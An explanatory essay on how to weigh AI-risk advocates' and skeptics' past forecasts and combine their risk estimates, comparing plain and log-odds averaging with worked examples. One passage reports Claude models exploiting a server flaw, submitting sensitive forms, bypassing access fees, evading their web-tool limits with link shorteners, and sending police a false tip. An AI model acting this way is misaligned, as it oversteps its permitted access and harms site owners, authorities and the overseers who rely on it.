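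Physicists have sometimes found evidence that doesn't depend on humanity's survival. In 2008 some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists replied that cosmic rays had been hitting dense stars for billions of years at higher energies than the collider would produce, and astronomers could see that the stars were still there. We have no similar evidence for advanced AI, because we can't observe what happened to other civilizations that built it.

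The observation problem answers the complaint that no prediction of extinction has ever come true. It doesn't excuse Ehrlich's failed predictions of famine, which billions of people would have survived to observe, or Yudkowsky's early dates for nanotechnology and AI, which anyone could check. It also limits the credit skeptics can claim. A skeptic who correctly predicts each year that humanity will survive hasn't shown any skill by doing so, because no one would be alive to see the prediction fail.

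### Warnings of smaller harms

Advocates also warn of harms that many people would survive to see, such as amateurs using AI to help make biological weapons. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial that tested part of this worry. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that together model how to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. Seventy-seven of them could use the internet and leading AI models with their safety filters off, while the other 76 had only the internet.

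Four novices in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. In a separate survey, specialists and superforecasters had predicted 27% for the AI group and 12% for the internet group, a gain of 15 percentage points from AI. A rough calculation from the results puts the true gain at about 7 points at most. The forecasters overestimated both how well novices would do and how much AI would help them. The second error favors people who expected less harm, but AI-risk advocates were not the only ones who made it, since some of the forecasters were superforecasters.

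The trial may have missed a real effect of AI, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6 times.

On computer-based tasks, by contrast, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The AI models often did better alone than when novices used them. People who warned that AI would give amateurs expert knowledge were therefore closer to the truth than people who expected that knowledge to turn quickly into laboratory skill. Models have improved greatly since mid-2025,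 and Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst case.

Advocates also predicted that capable AI systems would break restrictions to get things done. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four ways in which its Claude models did something like this on real websites:

- they exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
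- they submitted sensitive forms that they should not have submitted
- they got around a token or fee that restricted access to data
- they used link-shortening services to evade the limits of their own web tool

In one case, Anthropic had a Claude model invent and carry out example tasks on random webpages, and the model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the website marked the tip as spam, and the police learned of it from Anthropic more than eleven weeks later. Anthropic describes most of the behavior as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given.

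The report supports a modest version of the advocates' warning. It also counts against skeptics who thought AI would do only what people told it to. But persisting at an assigned task is very different from trying to seize power. Anthropic judged the cases to have had minimal real-world impact and to be much less severe than cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September.

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that the report does not give the number of incidents or the share of test runs with incidents. A skeptic who predicted that such behavior would be rare and mostly harmless could still be right. With those figures, anyone could score a forecast such as "fewer than one run in 10,000", as they can score the forecasts about the biology trial.

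### Which beliefs a miss touches

A failed prediction about AI progress can change an estimate of danger if the estimate depends on it. The calculation has two parts:

chance of catastrophe = chance that very powerful AI arrives × chance of catastrophe if it does

Suppose Ines and Jonas are both risk skeptics who put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at about 1%. Ines thinks very powerful AI has only a 10% chance of arriving but would be fairly dangerous if it did, with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Jonas gives it a 90% chance of arriving but thinks people will be able to control it, so he puts the chance of catastrophe at 1.1% if it arrives.

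Rapid progress then persuades both that such AI has a 95% chance of arriving. Ines's risk estimate rises to 9.5%, while Jonas's rises only from 0.99% to about 1.05%. Ines was skeptical of both AI's capabilities and its risk, and her low risk estimate depended on her mistaken view of capabilities. The skeptics in the 2023 study mostly resembled Jonas, since they too expected very capable AI this century.

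Yampolskiy's survey helps sort the other reasons people give for not worrying. He is an AI-risk advocate who compares some skeptics to climate change deniers, but his list of objections is useful to anyone. The second column shows how faster-than-expected progress would affect some of them.

| Reason for not worrying | Effect of faster AI progress |
|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI is too far off | weakens it directly |
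| There is no obvious path from present AI to human-level AI | weakens it if present methods produced the progress |
| AI will improve gradually, so people will have time to prepare | weakens it if the progress is sudden |
| People can always turn an AI off | no direct effect |
| Regulation will prevent problems | leaves less time to regulate |

A skeptic can also be right about timing and still draw the wrong conclusion. Yampolskiy argues that making AI safe may take even longer than building it, so a long wait would not justify delaying safety work.

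Likewise, disproving one of an advocate's beliefs may leave another standing. Suppose someone said in 2020 that superintelligent AI would exist by 2025 and would probably escape human control. The first claim was wrong. The second is about what would happen if such an AI existed, and nobody has tested it. The advocate may keep believing it but cannot count it as a successful prediction.

Sometimes a prediction of when AI will arrive rests on the same premise as the argument that it is dangerous. In Yudkowsky's basement scenario, nobody would have had time to react, which was part of his reason for alarm. If AI needs huge data centers, governments and rivals have a better chance of seeing it coming, which weakens that part of his case. His other reasons for thinking a superintelligent AI would be hard to control do not depend on where it is built.

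A wrong prediction can also reduce trust in a person's judgment on other subjects, even unrelated ones. The 2022 tournament found no clear link between short-term accuracy and estimates of long-term risk, so this loss of trust should be small unless the person used the same reasoning for the wrong prediction and the long-term estimate, as Caplan may have done.

### "You were wrong too"

Logicians call this reply *tu quoque*, Latin for "you too", and usually class it as a fallacy, but it has one legitimate use. Suppose a critic says that nobody should listen to people who have been wrong about AI, and then quotes LeCun on why AI is safe. An advocate can fairly bring up LeCun's failed claim about the object on the table. The critic must then either trust LeCun less too or give up the rule.

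The same reply would not work against Garfinkel, who never claimed a better record than Yudkowsky and takes the risk from AI seriously. It also fails when the critic never relied on the person who made the second mistake. For example, a risk skeptic who has never mentioned Piet Hut does not have to answer for his mistake.

The other side's mistakes also don't make one's own predictions correct. Luu describes Zitron's repeated forecasts that AI progress will stop as the reverse of Kurzweil's repeated forecasts of extremely fast progress. A fan of Zitron who brings up Kurzweil's missed predictions would be right about Kurzweil, but Zitron's claim that Meta is a dying company would still be wrong.

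Ana and Ben, who disagreed about how fast AI would progress, could each truthfully tell the other "you were wrong too", and they ended with equal weight. Suppose a third forecaster, Cleo, had said 50% about both the exam and the factory, and all three had started with equal weight. Multiplying the two probabilities each person gave to what happened gives 0.06 for Ana, 0.06 for Ben and 0.25 for Cleo. After rescaling, Ana and Ben have about 16% each and Cleo has 68%, although she claimed to know nothing about either question.

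## What equal discounting does to a risk estimate

A reader who has decided how much to trust an AI-risk advocate and a skeptic still has to combine their estimates. Suppose the advocate puts the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the skeptic puts it at 0.12%, the final medians of the two groups that debated the question in 2023.

### Two ways to average

The plain average multiplies each probability by that person's share of the weight and adds the results. With equal weights, this gives

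0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 0.12% ≈ 10.1%

The other common method averages log-odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 20% is odds of 0.25 (1 to 4) and 0.12% is odds of about 0.0012 (1 to 832). Log-odds are the logarithms of these numbers. Averaging them with equal weights amounts to multiplying the odds and taking the square root:

√(0.25 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.0173

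Odds of 0.0173 correspond to a probability of 1.7%. Unequal weighting raises each person's odds to the power of that person's share of the total weight, then multiplies the results.

| Weights | Plain average | Average of log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| equal | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| advocate's weight halved | 6.7% | 0.7% |
| skeptic's weight halved | 13.4% | 4.0% |
| both halved | 10.1% | 1.7% |

Suppose a reader bases their risk estimate only on the views of one advocate and one skeptic. If the two are equally wrong under a fair rule, the reader should discount both equally, for example by halving both weights. The estimate then stays the same, because it depends only on the ratio between the weights.

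The choice of averaging method changes the result more than the discount does. Switching from the plain average to log-odds divides the estimate by about six, while halving the advocate's weight takes only a third off the plain average. Suppose a precaution is worth taking when the risk is above 2%. A reader who uses the plain average should take it and one who uses log-odds should refuse it, whether or not they halve the advocate's weight.

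The two methods give such different results because the estimates are so far apart. The plain average depends almost entirely on the larger number. Replacing 0.12% with the lowest estimate among the 2023 skeptics, 0.0001%, lowers the plain average only from 10.1% to 10.0%, but it lowers the log-odds average from 1.7% to 0.05%.

### Which average fits this disagreement

In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) work out when each method gives the right answer. The plain average is right when one of several alternatives applies and nobody knows which. Suppose a claim about "Cambridge" has a 30% chance of being true if the speaker means the English city and an 80% chance if they mean the one in Massachusetts. If both meanings are equally likely, the claim has a 55% chance of being true.

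Averaging log-odds is right in other cases, such as when two people start from even odds and gather independent evidence, but each reports log-odds twice as large as their evidence justifies. Averaging halves the sum of their reports, which exactly cancels the exaggeration.

The dispute over AI risk looks more like the Cambridge case. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues, 2024), which summarizes the 2023 study, traces much of the gap between the two sides to differences in worldview that go beyond AI, such as whether the world usually changes slowly. A reader who thinks one side's starting point is right, but cannot tell which, should use the plain average. Halving the advocate's weight would then mean judging the skeptic's starting point twice as likely to be right. But both starting points could be wrong, in which case neither method has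 a firm justification.

The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives further reasons for the plain average. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so one unreliable person who names an extreme figure can move the result as far as they like. Averaging log-odds can also produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. Averaging their log-odds gives each event about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%.

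One commenter replied with a lottery example in which nine people give a ticket a 1 in 100 million chance of winning and a tenth gives it a 1 in 10 chance. The plain average is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket an excellent purchase. Other commenters reported that averaging log-odds does better than the plain average on real forecasting questions, including those on Metaculus. That is good evidence about similar questions, but nobody can score either method on existential catastrophes.

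As the lottery example shows, the plain average gives a sensible answer only if the advocate's 20% deserves to be taken seriously. A reader who thinks it is as baseless as the tenth person's guess should give it almost no weight, but a few missed dates aren't enough reason to think so.

### Adding the reader's own view

Most readers also have their own opinion. Suppose this reader would have said 3% before hearing from the advocate or the skeptic, and now counts that as a third estimate.

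| Weights | Plain average | Average of log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| all three equal | 7.7% | 2.1% |
| advocate and skeptic both halved | 6.5% | 2.3% |
| advocate and skeptic both cut to a tenth | 4.2% | 2.7% |

The discount now has an effect, because the reader's share of the total weight grows as the other two shrink. This moves both averages toward the reader's estimate of 3%. The advocate and the skeptic together have a plain average of 10.1% and a log-odds average of 1.7%, so discounting both people equally lowers the plain average and raises the log-odds average.

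For a reader who began at 1%, both averages would fall. For one who began at 10%, the plain average would stay at about 10.0%, while the log-odds average would rise from 3.1% to 4.2%. So discounting both sides doesn't consistently make AI look safer or more dangerous.

Much therefore depends on where the 3% came from. It equals the AI experts' median for human extinction in the 2022 tournament. A reader who took it from there is relying on a third group of forecasters, whose record includes underestimating progress on the Mathematical Olympiad. If it came from reading advocates and skeptics, the reader is counting their views twice. If it is a gut feeling, it probably has no track record.

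The calculation halves the weights of two people who made public predictions but leaves the reader's own weight unchanged, as if the reader had foreseen everything. Having no record of predictions doesn't justify that exemption. If the reader halves all three weights, the results return to 7.7% and 2.1%.

Some readers may not want to treat their own view as one estimate among three. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, point out that a person may care about someone else's opinion only for the evidence behind it. Such a person would start from their own estimate and ask what the advocate and the skeptic know that should change it. This method is better when possible, but it requires judging the evidence, which most people who defer to others cannot do.

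### Correcting an estimate instead of giving it less weight

All these calculations use the advocate's 20% and the skeptic's 0.12% as stated. If someone's record shows that their estimates tend to be too high or too low, a reader could instead correct the estimate and keep its weight the same.

Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah argued about this in the comments on Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. Both thought Yudkowsky was overconfident. Garfinkel proposed giving Yudkowsky's estimates no special weight, but Ngo wanted to adjust for the overconfidence and then give the adjusted view considerable weight, because he thought coherent pictures of such a hard problem were rare and worth more than well-calibrated numbers.

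Ngo's calculation concerned a hypothetical organization that Shah had brought up, devoted to solving Yudkowsky's health problems so that he could do more research. Ngo assumed that its value depended mainly on whether Yudkowsky was right about a few key claims. He supposed that Yudkowsky would put this at 90%, while he himself and all other safety researchers would put it at 10%. Deferring entirely to Yudkowsky would then make the organization look nine times as valuable as deferring entirely to Ngo. But if a funder halves Yudkowsky's 90% and gives the result 30% of the weight, the combined figure is

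0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.1 ≈ 0.2

The corrected estimate of 20% is only about twice Ngo's own 10%, a difference he called "pretty low". For a single probability, though, correcting an estimate is not really different from reducing its weight. Giving Yudkowsky's uncorrected 90% a weight of 13%, and Ngo's 10% the rest, also produces about 20%.

Shah objected that someone's chance of being right is a poor measure of their proposal's value. By Ngo's reasoning, a donor who thought deworming's supporters had a 70% chance of being right would value deworming only 1.4 times as highly as a donor who thought they had a 50% chance. The amount of good deworming would do if its supporters were right would hardly affect the comparison.

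Shah also gave a case in which the choice greatly changes a funder's priorities. He had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom from AI at about 99.99%. On that estimate, work to prevent extinction from engineered diseases would matter in only one future in 10,000, so a funder should value it 10,000 times less. Shah's own estimate was below 50%, which would reduce the work's value by less than half. A funder who deferred completely to Yudkowsky would probably abandon the work, but one who first halved the 99.99% would reduce its value by only about half.

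Shah's example is strongest against complete deference. If the funder defers only partly, the result again depends heavily on the method of averaging. Suppose the funder gives 30% of the weight to Yudkowsky's uncorrected figure and 70% to an estimate of 50%. A plain average gives humanity a 35% chance of escaping doom from AI, so disease work loses less than a third of the value it had at 50%. Averaging the log-odds gives a chance of about 6%, and the work loses almost nine-tenths of its value.

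Ngo replied that Shah was deferring one question at a time. A person who thinks AI is by far the greatest danger may also think that extra money can do little about it, and a funder who adopts only the first opinion misrepresents that person's advice. The same problem arises with Ines and Jonas, who each put the risk at about 1%. Averaging their chances that very powerful AI arrives (10% and 90%) and their chances of catastrophe if it does (10% and 1.1%), then multiplying the results, gives

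50% × 5.55% ≈ 2.8%

which is nearly three times what either of them believes. Averaging their final estimates avoids this.

A month later, *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* (Ngo, 2022) proposed combining recommendations instead of probabilities. Each worldview would yield a plan, and a bargaining process would give each worldview the most influence over the decisions that were most important according to it. A track record is then a proxy for the quality of someone's advice. Ngo would give more credit for original predictions that pointed in the right direction than for precise probabilities, since an overconfident person may rank the options just as a well-calibrated person would.

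That would soften many of Yudkowsky's penalties under a Brier score. To treat skeptics equally, a grader would have to soften their penalties too, which is difficult because "things will stay much the same" is seldom an original prediction, even when it is correct and saves people from acting on a false alarm.

Weights still matter for splitting a budget between the views. As Shah pointed out in the original exchange, lowering one view's weight from 0.5 to 0.3 moves a fifth of the budget to the others.

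### The matching correction for a skeptic

If an advocate's estimates are twice as high as they should be, halving 20% to 10% is an obvious correction. There is no equally obvious correction for a skeptic who was too sure that something would not happen. Halving the skeptic's 99.88% confidence that there will be no catastrophe would raise the risk estimate to about 50%, far too large a change for a small adjustment. But doubling the skeptic's risk estimate from 0.12% to 0.24% would barely affect the plain average.

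Overconfidence can also mean stating log-odds that are too far from zero. Tammet and colleagues show that if a person exaggerates their log-odds by some factor, dividing by that factor corrects the estimate. Halving log-odds moves every probability toward 50%, so it raises the skeptic's estimate from 0.12% to 3.4% and also raises the advocate's, from 20% to 33%.

The advocate's critics have the opposite in mind. They think the advocate strays too far from a low starting estimate, so a correction should move the advocate's estimate toward that starting point, not toward 50%. In the last row of the table, both people's estimates move halfway to 3%, measured in log-odds.

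| Correction | Advocate | Skeptic | Plain average | Average of log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 20% | 0.12% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| halve the advocate's risk, double the skeptic's | 10% | 0.24% | 5.1% | 1.6% |
| halve both people's log-odds | 33% | 3.4% | 18.3% | 11.6% |
| move both halfway to 3% | 8.1% | 0.6% | 4.3% | 2.3% |

All three corrections treat the two people alike in some sense, but their results range from 1.6% to 18.3%. Counting the reader's 3% as a third estimate and giving each person half the reader's weight also produces the 2.3% in the last row, because in log-odds this is the same as moving each person's estimate halfway toward the reader's. A reader who corrects the estimates therefore still has to ask where the 3% came from.

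The size of the correction should depend on the person's record, but it is much harder to measure for a skeptic. A reader could usually tell from fifty predictions at 20% whether the events were happening twice as often as stated, but would need thousands of predictions at 0.12%, because only about one in 833 should come true. The superforecasters' miss on the Olympiad suggests they were too sure AI would not advance so quickly, but a single event cannot show whether to multiply their low estimates by two or by twenty.

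### Shared errors and short records

Averaging works best when people's errors fall on opposite sides of the truth and partly cancel. But the advocate and the skeptic may share a mistake, as the tournament's experts and superforecasters did about AI progress. The two groups of 2023 drew on much the same public debate, so both could have overlooked the same danger or the same reason for safety. The right answer could then lie above 20% or below 0.12%, where no weighted average of the two estimates could reach it. Moving toward the reader's 3% would not help if the reader had overlooked the same thing.

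Shared evidence also rules out a third method, multiplying the odds. If two people start at 50%, gather independent evidence and each arrive at 25%, this method correctly gives a combined estimate of 10%, lower than either person's. But people who have read the same essays and debated each other for two months do not have independent evidence, so multiplying their odds would count the same arguments twice.

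The weights are very uncertain. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) calculated weights for pairs of AI forecasters from their earlier forecasts. It compared the models in 16 groups, each sharing more than 1,000 yes-or-no questions. In 11 groups, a weighted pair of weaker models did at least as well as the strongest single model. A forecaster with a worse record can therefore improve an average, but finding the right weight took far more shared questions than any advocate and skeptic have answered.

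When the record is short, a single question can largely determine the weights. If an advocate and a skeptic started with equal weights and differed as much on one question as the experts and superforecasters did on the Olympiad, the one who did better would end up with 79% of the weight and the other with 21%. If the advocate had done better, the combined risk would be 15.8% by the plain average and 7.5% by log-odds. If the skeptic had, it would be 4.3% by the plain average and 0.4% by log-odds.
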